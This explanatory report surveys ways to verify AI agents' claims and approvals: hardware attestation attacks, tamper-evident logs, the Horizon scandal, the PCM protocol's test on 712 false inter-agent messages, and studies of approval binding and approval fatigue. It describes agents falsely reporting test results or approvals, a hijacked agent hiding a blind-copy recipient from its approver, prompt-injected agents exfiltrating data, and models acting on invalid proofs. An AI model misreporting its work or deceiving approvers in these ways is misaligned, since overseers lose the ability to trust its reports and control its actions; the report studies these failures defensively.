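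Researchers have also repeatedly broken the hardware's protections. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue and an independent researcher showed that someone with physical access to a server could get at protected data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protections still do not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

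In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another physical attack, which could forge attestations on Intel's TDX. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD accepted the findings but said the attack fell outside their threat models, the kinds of attack they design their products to resist. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope but chose to mitigate.

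These replies make the computer's location important. If the shop keeps the machine in its back office, it has the physical access that the manufacturers exclude, and the shop is the party that the payments service is trying to check. The same attestation deserves more weight when it comes from a large cloud company's guarded data centre, where the shop's staff cannot touch the hardware.

A guarded building doesn't help if the cloud company is the attacker. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had found a way for a malicious cloud host to forge attestations on AMD's system without physical access. In November The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two more attacks on the same technology, one of which could also forge attestations.

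Manufacturers issue fixes for flaws that fall within their threat models. For example, Intel (2026) released firmware updates in August for high-severity flaws in TDX. An update protects the payments service only if the shop's computer has installed it, so the verifier must also reject attestations from machines that still run the old firmware.

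## What makes a log count as evidence?

A signed approval or a hardware attestation helps the payments service decide about a refund at 14:40. An auditor who asks about it six months later needs the shop's log. If the log is an ordinary file, anyone with access to it can rewrite it, and that may include the agent. Several things can go wrong:

- Someone changes "$1,200" to "$120" after the refund has gone out.
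- Someone deletes a record, or never writes it.
- Someone adds an approval in June and dates it March.
- The shop shows the auditor one version of the log and the payments service another.

### Hash chains

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published a way to date digital documents. An inventor who needs to prove that a notebook page existed by a certain day, for example, sends a hash of the page to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed certificate with the time. The service might accept a bribe to sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta made each certificate depend on the one before it.

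The same idea protects a log. If the records are r1, r2, r3 and so on, the logging software computes:

- h1 = hash(r1)
- h2 = hash(h1, r2)
- h3 = hash(h2, r3)

Changing r2 changes h2, h3 and every later hash. But whoever controls the log can recompute them all, so a chain that only the shop holds proves very little. It becomes evidence once somebody outside the shop has a copy of a later hash. Suppose the payments service saves the shop's latest hash every evening. If the shop altered or inserted a March record in June, the recomputed chain would not match the hashes that the service saved in March. Surety, a company that grew out of Haber and Stornetta's work, went further and printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week.

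### Protecting old records from a later break-in

The nightly copy leaves the current day's records exposed. A hostile email that takes control of the complaints agent at 14:30 could have it rewrite what happened at 14:00. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a scheme for this kind of attack, in which the key changes with every record:

1. A trusted machine gives the logging computer a secret key, A1, and keeps a copy.
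2. The computer writes record 1 and adds a keyed hash of the log so far, using A1.
3. It computes A2 = hash(A1) and erases A1.
4. It uses A2 for record 2, then computes A3, and so on.

An attacker who breaks in just before record 50 finds only the key A50. Computing A49 from A50 is infeasible, so the attacker cannot produce valid keyed hashes for altered versions of the first 49 records. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A1 and use them to check the hashes.

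From record 50 onwards the attacker can write anything. The attacker can also cut recent records off the end, and the trusted machine can detect this only if it has the expected number of records. The scheme protects an honest shop from a later intruder, but it relies on the computer to erase its old keys, so a shop that secretly kept A1 could rewrite its whole log.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To show that one early record belongs to a chain of a million, the shop may have to supply a hash for nearly every later record, which comes to about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, requires far less data.

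Take a log of eight records, in which Alice's approval for order 81 is record 6. The software hashes each record and then hashes the results together in pairs until only one is left:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |
| Pairs | H12 = hash(H1, H2), and likewise H34, H56 and H78 |
| Fours | H1234 = hash(H12, H34) and H5678 = hash(H56, H78) |
| Root | R8 = hash(H1234, H5678) |

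The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records, and this signed note is a checkpoint. An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that a record is in the log. For record 6 the list is H5, H78 and H1234. The payments service, which has the approval and the checkpoint, does the rest:

1. It hashes the approval to get H6.
2. It computes hash(H5, H6) to get H56.
3. It computes hash(H56, H78) to get H5678.
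4. It computes hash(H1234, H5678) and compares the result with the signed root.

If anyone has changed a digit of the approval, H6 will be different, and so will the root. The service never sees the other seven records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages between AI agents, describes a further precaution in the standard design. The software puts one fixed byte in front of a record before hashing it, and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could join H5 and H6, present the result as a record, and have a valid proof for a record that nobody wrote.

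### Has the log only grown?

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log at a single checkpoint. If the operator signs a new checkpoint, the auditor also needs to know that the old records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. A consistency proof shows this without anyone rereading the log.

Suppose the auditor saved a checkpoint when the log had six records, with root R6 = hash(H1234, H56). The log now has eight records, and the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor checks that hash(H1234, H56) equals the old root, R6, and that hash(H1234, hash(H56, H78)) equals the new root, R8. If the shop had altered record 2 in the meantime, the value of H1234 that matches the old root would not match the new one.

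A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one with the approval and one without. It could give checkpoints from the first tree to the payments service and checkpoints from the second to the auditor, and every proof would succeed. The two readers would discover this only by comparing checkpoints.

Witnesses can compare checkpoints on the readers' behalf. A witness is an outside party that countersigns a checkpoint only if, according to Ghosh, it is consistent with every checkpoint the witness has seen before. If both readers require the signature of the same honest witness, the operator can't keep showing them separate trees. With five witnesses, each reader could require three signatures, because any two groups of three share at least one member. If one witness might be dishonest, each reader should require four, because any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so at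 least two honest ones have seen both checkpoints.

Witnesses check only that the tree has grown properly. They don't read the records and have no idea whether Alice approved anything.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind protects websites. A browser connecting to a bank relies on a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular key belongs to the bank's site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Google had no public list to check for certificates issued in its name.

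Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, which use Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate soon. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates from publicly trusted authorities that lack these timestamps.

That rule also works well against missing records. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but the certificate is of little use if major browsers reject it. The payments service could likewise refuse any approval without proof of logging. Alice could then watch the log for approvals in her name and find out if someone had stolen her signing key.

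Public certificate logs don't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, and they help only if somebody checks them. In 2015, Google found in the logs that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. In September 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare admitted that a Croatian certificate authority had been issuing unauthorized certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses since February 2024. Cloudflare had not noticed them, although they were in public logs.

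### Logging any signed statement

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the method from certificates to signed statements of any kind. Their design, SCITT, became a proposed internet standard in 2026 under the number RFC 9943. They wrote it for software suppliers, who might log a list of a program's components or the results of a security scan, but it would work for a refund approval too:

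1. Alice signs the approval.
2. A transparency service, which runs the log, checks her signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
3. The service adds the approval to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. The agent sends the approval and the receipt to the payments service, which can check both without contacting the log.

The standard's example receipt, for the last statement in a log of eight, contains three hashes, like the proof for record 6. The transparency service must also log its registration policy, so an auditor can see which rules applied on the day. Alice can log a hash of the approval instead of its text to keep the customer's details private.

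Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a receipt doesn't show that a statement is true. An issuer can log a false statement, by mistake or on purpose, and registration proves only that the issuer made it. Statements also may not appear in the log in the order in which people signed them. If Alice's approval was logged at 14:05, it existed by then, but if it was logged at 14:50, nine minutes after the refund was paid, the log can't show whether she signed it before the payment or afterwards to cover for the agent.

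Issuers may also log some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This gives the shop a reason to log statements it wants to use, such as the approval, but not statements that would get in its way. If Alice signs "I withdraw my approval" at 14:20 and the shop never logs it, checking receipts won't show the payments service that she withdrew it.

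The tools for using SCITT are also incomplete. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which defines the requests that programs would send to a transparency service, was still a draft in May 2026.

### Who writes the record?

All these methods protect a record after somebody has written it. If the complaints agent writes "Alice approved this refund" and the shop stores that in a Merkle tree with five witnesses, the log is very good evidence that the agent made the claim, but it doesn't show that Alice approved the refund. When Advani's customer-service agents announced refunds that the database didn't contain, a tamper-evident log of their messages would have preserved the false announcements just as well as the true ones. In Ghosh's tests, models of six existing protocols, including one built on SCITT receipts, each accepted at least 504 of 712 false messages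 between agents.

Software companies faced this problem before AI agents did. Building a program from source code takes many automatic steps, and some of them run code from outside suppliers. Provenance is a signed record of what went into the program and how the company built it. If the build steps wrote their own provenance, a malicious step could insert a back door and record that it had used only clean source code. Ghosh explains that under SLSA, a widely used framework for supply-chain security, the platform running the build should therefore write the provenance, rather than the steps themselves. At SLSA's stricter levels, the steps must also have no access to the key that signs the record.

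The platform then becomes a trust root. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a software company. Their malware replaced a source file during the build, and SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. Provenance from that system could have listed all the right source files even though one had been replaced.

In the refund example, the agent is like a build step. The approvals system should record that Alice approved, and the payments service should record that it paid $120. The agent can still add information that no other system has, such as why it thought the customer deserved the money, so long as the log marks this as the agent's own account. The separation fails if the agent has an administrator's password for the approvals system, because the agent could then have created the approval record itself.

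### Horizon

A record can come from a separate system, survive unaltered for years and still be wrong. From 1999 the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. When branches had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran them responsible and prosecuted many. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015. A group of subpostmasters proved in a civil case in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions that still stood.

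One of Horizon's faults came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze. The subpostmaster pressed enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which put the accounts out by £24,000. A Merkle tree would have preserved the three false entries along with the correct one. Better logging might have helped with a different problem. Fujitsu's staff could change branch records remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

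English law made Horizon's errors hard to challenge. Since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the other side has to prove that it worked. Before 2000, section 69 of a 1984 Act allowed a court to admit a computer's record only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing that section.

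According to Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall thinks the Law Commission made a "colossal" error in assuming that most computer errors are either obvious to the user or the user's own fault. Subpostmasters could not see Horizon's bugs. The Post Office, which had argued for the change in the law, knew about bugs that it did not disclose to the people it prosecuted. By contrast, the railway in the 1913 freight-rate case could see and answer the evidence against it.

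It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any subpostmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and noted that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Still, the presumption can affect a case without anyone quoting it, because prosecutors don't have to show that the software was sound.

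The old rule, section 69, was not very demanding either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. The Post Office might likewise have satisfied a court with an employee's assurance that Horizon was working. That would have been another self-report, when the subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's records of known faults.

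### Attempts to change the presumption

In 2024, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, proposed an amendment to a data bill. The amendment came closer to requiring such records by listing what a court could consider when deciding whether a system is reliable, including how the operator protects the data, how it finds and fixes errors, and how often an independent body audits the system.

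When the Ministry of Justice asked the public for views in January 2025, it suggested limiting reform to evidence generated by software (including AI), such as accounts or automatic fraud alerts. The reform would not cover material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An AI agent's log would contain both kinds. A stored copy of the customer's email is a recording, but the entry "approval verified" is a conclusion that software reached.

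A year later the ministry was still studying the replies. On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants. But she feared that the criminal courts would come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone and database behind a text message or medical record. She saw a much better case for reform where a conviction depends solely or mainly on computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

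Its supporters returned with a redrafted version on 10 March. By then the government planned to work through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix", according to Parallel Parliament, and asked how a defendant could prove a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but said the plan left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which UK Parliament published on 8 May.

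## How can one agent check what another says happened?

An auditor may have months to examine a log, but AI agents often act on each other's messages within seconds. Suppose the complaints agent passes the refund on order 81 to a payments agent, and says that Alice approved it and that the refund software has passed its tests. The payments agent saw neither event. A signature can show that the complaints agent sent the message, but not that the agent's claims are true.

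A false claim can also spread among agents. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) examined groups of AI agents that each held part of the evidence and had to work out the facts together. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence could do serious damage, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating its false evidence after it had left. Agents with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but left it uncertain rather than correct. If three agents tell a bookkeeping agent that Alice approved the refund, all three may be repeating what the complaints agent said, so the bookkeeping agent needs to know who has first-hand evidence.

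### Somebody else keeps the records

Ghosh designed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) for this problem. It borrows its structure from proof-carrying code, but the "proof" is a set of log records that somebody other than the agent wrote. A separate program, the signer, holds all the keys and keeps a Merkle log. The agent can't read the keys or write to the log. For the refund, PCM works as follows:

1. The complaints agent asks the signer for a grant that covers refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. The signer records the request and puts it to Alice.
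2. Alice approves, through a login that the signer recognises as hers. The signer records her answer and issues the grant.
3. The complaints agent writes its message to the payments agent. It lists its claims and attaches the log records that support each one, with inclusion proofs.
4. The signer adds the time and a nonce, and signs the message as coming from the complaints agent.
5. Software on the payments agent's side checks the signatures, the inclusion proofs and the records, without contacting the signer.

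The signature on a message shows which agent sent it. The signer doesn't check whether the claims in the message are true, so the evidence for them has to come from the records.

Some of those records are stronger evidence than others. If the complaints agent runs the software tests itself and reports that they passed, the signer logs this as the agent's own report. For stronger evidence, the shop has to run the tests through an executor, a separate program that runs the command and sends the result straight to the signer. Both records go into the same log, with equally valid inclusion proofs. The payments agent can tell them apart because the signer marks each record with who reported it, and the complaints agent can't change that mark.

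*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposed a simpler version of this separation. The program that runs the agent makes every tool call and produces a receipt for it, using a keyed hash whose key the language model can't access. If the model's output mentions a call that never happened, no valid receipt exists for it. As with a macaroon, anyone who can check such a receipt can also forge one. A shop can still use these receipts to catch its own agent's mistakes, but they work less well between two companies, which is why PCM uses public-key signatures.

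### Proven, unproven or failed

PCM gives each claim one of three results:

- **Proven:** the evidence is valid, and a record that does not rest on the agent's word establishes exactly what the claim states.
- **Unproven:** the claim has no evidence, or only the agent's own report, or evidence of something less, such as an attempt to connect to a website when the claim is that the agent reached it.
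- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, the evidence is invalid, or the records do not support the claim.

A claim that rests only on the agent's own reports can never be proven, however many the agent attaches, but it doesn't fail either, because the reports may be true. If "proven" and "failed" were the only results, the payments agent would have to treat an honest agent that lacks evidence either as a liar or as an agent with proof. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

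The results for the individual claims then determine what happens to the message. A demonstration that comes with the software uses nearly the same refund as the one here:

| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund $120 on order 81, with the records of Alice's approval | Accept |
| The same, plus a claim without evidence that the tests passed | Accept as unproven |
| Refund $120, but with one hash in the evidence altered | Reject |
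| Refund $500, with Alice's genuine approval for up to $200 | Reject |

"Accept as unproven" means that no check has failed, but the payments agent has only the sender's word for part of the message. The agent can choose a strict setting, which rejects a request unless every kind of claim it requires is proven. The result also has to stay with the claim. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) finds that agents often lose the label "unverified" when they summarise or store a claim, and recommends keeping that status as structured data attached to it.

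PCM covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a certain internet host, and that it wrote a certain file. It cannot prove, for example, that a customer's email describes a broken vase. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with claims that cite a source. It notes that a genuine citation or a genuine record of the agent's work can be attached to the wrong claim. Its receipts therefore tie each claim to the exact passage, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim. This independently supports PCM's central rule that a claim needs its own records and that a valid log alone is not enough.

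### What did Alice approve?

An agent can misrepresent an approval because it chooses the names of its own tool calls. It could give a harmless call a misleading name, get Alice to approve it, and later present her answer as permission for a refund. An early draft of PCM would have accepted her answer as proof that she had approved the refund.

The current version requires three linked records: the action the agent wanted to take, the signer's question to Alice about that action, and her answer. The answer must come from a person the shop has named as an approver. Another AI agent can't give it, and a person can't approve a request from her own agent.

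A genuine approval may be for a different request. Ghosh at first left the receiver to compare the approval with the request, but testing showed that a receiver relying on PCM's verdict alone would accept Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 refund. The protocol can now make this comparison itself. If a type of request requires an approval, the approval must cover the specific request being made.

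### 712 false messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were false. The messages were based on real events in which the software ran tests, fetched web pages, wrote files and recorded people's answers. They were labelled true or false according to what had happened, not any checking program's verdict. Some of the false messages described events that never took place or misreported how they ended. Others used forged records, records from another agent's work, expired or widened grants, or old messages sent again. The rest exploited differences in how two programs can read the same address or number.

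PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. In five of the accepted messages, the agent cited a test pass even though the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. All ten messages cited genuine records, but those records were out of date when the messages arrived.

The benchmark contained exactly ten messages that cited outdated results, and all ten got through. Ten out of 712 is 1.4%, but that rate doesn't predict how often PCM would be wrong in use. An agent that always cited outdated results would succeed every time unless the receiver made further checks.

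Before the first run, Ghosh had written down four hypotheses, and two of them failed:

- PCM would accept no false message. It accepted 10.
- PCM would prove at least 99% of honest claims that had good evidence. It proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%.
- Claims that rested only on the agent's own report would all be unproven. All 72 were.
- Two separately written checking programs would agree on every message. They agreed on all 926.

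The two honest claims that PCM failed to prove came from agents that had reached a website and received a "not found" error, which the log recorded as a failed call. PCM also rejected 18 of 35 true messages that used unusual spellings or number formats. These rejections are mostly nuisances, because an honest agent can often rewrite the message and send it again, but a shop would have to set up its agents with some care.

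The overhead per message is small. A message with one claim and its proof takes up about 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without the proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond. The sender also has to wait about a second for the signer to issue a checkpoint that includes the new records.

### What other protocols catch

Ghosh then ran the same messages through models of six protocols already in use. Three mainly establish who sent a message. A2A, which Google introduced for communication between agents, lets an agent's owner sign a card that describes the agent. Fetch.ai's uAgents signs each message, and RFC 9421 is a standard for signing web requests. The other three are the log standard SCITT and the two payment protocols, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

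| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 | What it mainly catches |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with a signed card | 712 | Nothing in this test |
| uAgents | 702 | Messages meant for another receiver |
| RFC 9421 with a check for repeats | 682 | Some repeated messages |
| SCITT receipts | 550 | Forged or unlogged records |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 | False approvals and grants |
| AP2 | 504 | False approvals and grants |
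| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 | All of the above |
| PCM | 10 | Everything except outdated evidence |

Checking who sent a report barely helps to establish whether it is true, because a lying agent can sign a false report. However, the model of RFC 9421 caught 30 of 50 repeated messages. It missed some of the rest because it kept its list of used nonces only in memory and lost the list when it restarted.

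SCITT receipts show that a record is in a log, but SCITT has no rule about which record supports which claim. An agent can attach a genuine record of a failed test to the claim that the test passed, and the receipt is still valid. SCITT also doesn't distinguish an agent's own report from a record that somebody else made.

AP2 caught 132 of 153 false approvals. But 450 of the false messages were about tests, websites or files, for which nobody signs a payment mandate, and AP2 and Verifiable Intent accepted all of them. A receiver that required messages to pass AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together still accepted 365 false messages (51%), including every one that relied on the agent's own report. The three protocols check different things, but none of them links a claim about a test to a record made by someone other than the sender.

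The totals depend on the mix of lies tested, and this mix makes the payment protocols look worse than they are. AP2 is meant to authorize purchases, so most of the benchmark tested it on something it was not designed to do. Among the 90 messages about false authority, AP2 accepted 21, Verifiable Intent accepted 26 and PCM accepted none. PCM still has a clear advantage there, but a much smaller one than in the totals, 10 against 504.

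In another respect, the scores overstate AP2's performance. It rejected 63 false approvals only because the test messages lacked data that its model needed. Ghosh estimates that a faithful count would be about 553 accepted messages instead of 504.

### An honest signer

PCM's score warrants caution. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, including the list of lies. The models of the other protocols came after PCM's results and follow the published specifications instead of running the real software. All the tests ran on one computer.

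The final score of 1.4% also comes from a second attempt. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh changed the protocol to stop 13 of them, added 47 messages that tested the changes, and ran the benchmark again. Benchmarks are meant to find flaws, and Ghosh deserves credit for reporting the earlier score. But the final score partly measures how well PCM handles false messages that its designer had already seen. A test with new ones invented by another team would be much more informative.

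All of this also depends on the signer, because anyone who obtains its key can forge messages, grants and log records. Witnesses can help expose a forged log, but they don't countersign messages or grants. The executor must also report results truthfully, since the signer just records what it reports.

How much a signer helps depends on who runs it. If the shop owns both agents, a signer on a separate machine protects it well against an agent that makes mistakes or follows a hostile email. If the payments agent belongs to another company, that company still has to trust the shop, which could invent an approval from Alice and produce flawless evidence for it. The other company might therefore want an outside party to run the signer, or a hardware attestation that the signer is running the published software.

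The proofs are also narrow. Proof that the tests passed shows only that a particular command finished without an error, and the tests may have checked nothing important, so the receiver has to decide in advance which tests it will accept. PCM cannot prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach.

### Who may speak, who may authorize and who may act

An agent can receive a correct verdict from a protocol and ignore it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models respond to messages about approvals, and separates three powers that are easy to confuse. In its example, an agent is told that somebody has approved a $100 expense claim, when nobody has. The agent that delivers the message may have no right to approve anything, the people who can approve may have no access to the payment tool, and the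 agent that can ask the tool to pay may have no authority to decide that it should.

Zhu and colleagues define an "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid approval for a false claim. If a policy lists several groups of people who can approve an action together, the cut is the size of the smallest group. It is one if Alice can approve refunds alone, and two if refunds need approval from any two of Alice, Bob and Carol. This assumes that each person controls a separate key. If Alice and Bob keep their keys on the same laptop, stealing it may give an attacker both approvals.

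Each task in the experiments had two versions, one where the claim was true and one where it was false. Unless the researchers deliberately changed something else, the model saw the same text in both, so it could not tell them apart. The experiments therefore measured how far a model relies on what it is told. Zhu and colleagues kept separate records of what the model asked the tool to do and what the tool did.

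A model's impression that a message looks official is no substitute for checking it, because models often respond to signs of authority, but inconsistently. In one experiment, messages that came with authenticated, delegated authority made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super choose the protected action more often, by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false and by a similar amount when it was true. In another experiment, the message showed a verified identity but gave the sender no authority to approve. Claude still never chose the action and Llama 4 Maverick still chose it 98% of the time, while Nemotron dropped from 50% to zero. Yet irrelevant metadata, which the researchers had included as a neutral comparison, raised Nemotron's rate to 83%.

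The route a message took made little difference if its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which the researchers had defined as at least 10 points. When the agents along the route could rewrite the message, 10 of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, but no effect appeared in more than two of the four models.

The clearest results came from messages with invalid proofs of approval. Here ordinary software guarded the tool and checked each proof before acting:

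| Model | Asked for the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected, because the researchers built the software to reject every invalid proof. The other column shows how much some models need that software, partly because a model reads only a description of the proof. It may notice an old date, but it can't tell that a signature is mathematically wrong. Ghosh likewise recommends that software check each PCM message before the receiving model reads it, discard the rejected ones, and label every remaining claim as either proven or based only on the sender's word.

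The software could not stop a false claim that came with a valid proof. In a test with Llama, false claims never led to the protected action when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut, and always did when the attacker controlled enough. Only Llama took part in the full test, because Claude and Nemotron had failed behavioural checks in a pilot. The result therefore illustrates how the mechanism works but can't show how models in general would behave.

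Requiring more signers makes such an attack harder, but it may also block legitimate work. When the policy required two signers out of three, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified. The tasks were all artificial, so the results don't show how often either problem would occur in a real company.

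## Does an approval still cover the action when it is carried out?

Even if the payments agent has proof that Alice approved a refund, the refund may not be what she agreed to. The complaints agent may have described one action to her and then taken another. Or the facts may have changed since she approved it, much as with the ten false messages that PCM accepted because they cited genuine but outdated records. A better approval screen can fix the first problem, but it can't show her changes that happen after she approves.

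### Approving a description

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss, but an attacker has taken control of the agent. The agent adds the attacker's address as a blind copy, then asks the user to approve sending the report to her boss. The request is accurate but omits the blind copy. She approves the email as described, and the agent sends the report to both her boss and the attacker.

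In *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill list carrying out a different action from the one approved as one of twelve attacks on approvals. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. Similarly, European payment rules already require a payer's confirmation code to match the amount and payee on the screen, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

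Their system, ASU, puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent sends the gateway the action it wants to take, with every detail filled in.
2. The gateway rewrites the action in a standard form, stores it and computes its hash.
3. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway built from the stored action. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
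4. If the user approves, her phone signs the hash, an identifier and a nonce.
5. The gateway carries out the stored action once. If the agent now sends different details, the gateway refuses.

The signature and the stored copy stop the agent from switching actions after the approval. When an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, a scripted attacker succeeded every time at changing the details, reusing the approval or extending it to a new recipient. None of these attacks worked against ASU.

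Binding doesn't help if the user approves the wrong action, so what the card shows matters too. The researchers replayed 609 attacks in which the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% when the gateway did. The approver in this test was a program that always compared the card with the task. Another program, which accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, did no better with the gateway's card until the researchers removed the explanation.

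Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so the researchers also tested 15 current models as approvers. All 15 approved the email with the hidden copy when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's card. Across 23 attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. But with the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals cited placeholder text in the test emails. Excluding those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

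The phone did not work measurably better than a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but no experiment let the attacker control that computer's screen. The phone's signature also lets other people verify the approval later.

Many developers use tools that lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software that runs agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could test, somebody could change the action after the approval. AP2, the payment protocol, handles binding well but display less well. It ties a payment to the merchant's identifier, but its sample card displays a name the merchant chose, so two merchants can look the same to a shopper.

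### An accurate screen can leave out the history

A card can list every detail of an action and still not show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

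The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
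| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Fuller information more than halved the unsafe approvals, but it doubled the time per decision and led volunteers to refuse a few legitimate requests. The benefit of the summary over the plain log could be due to chance. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe, whereas people who supervise real agents see far more requests, nearly all of them harmless.

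### Approvers who click through

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

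The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own replacement for human approval, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes cannot easily explain why people did worse in longer sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout. Users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that people engage more with a few large questions than with many small ones.

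The problem is worse when a request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

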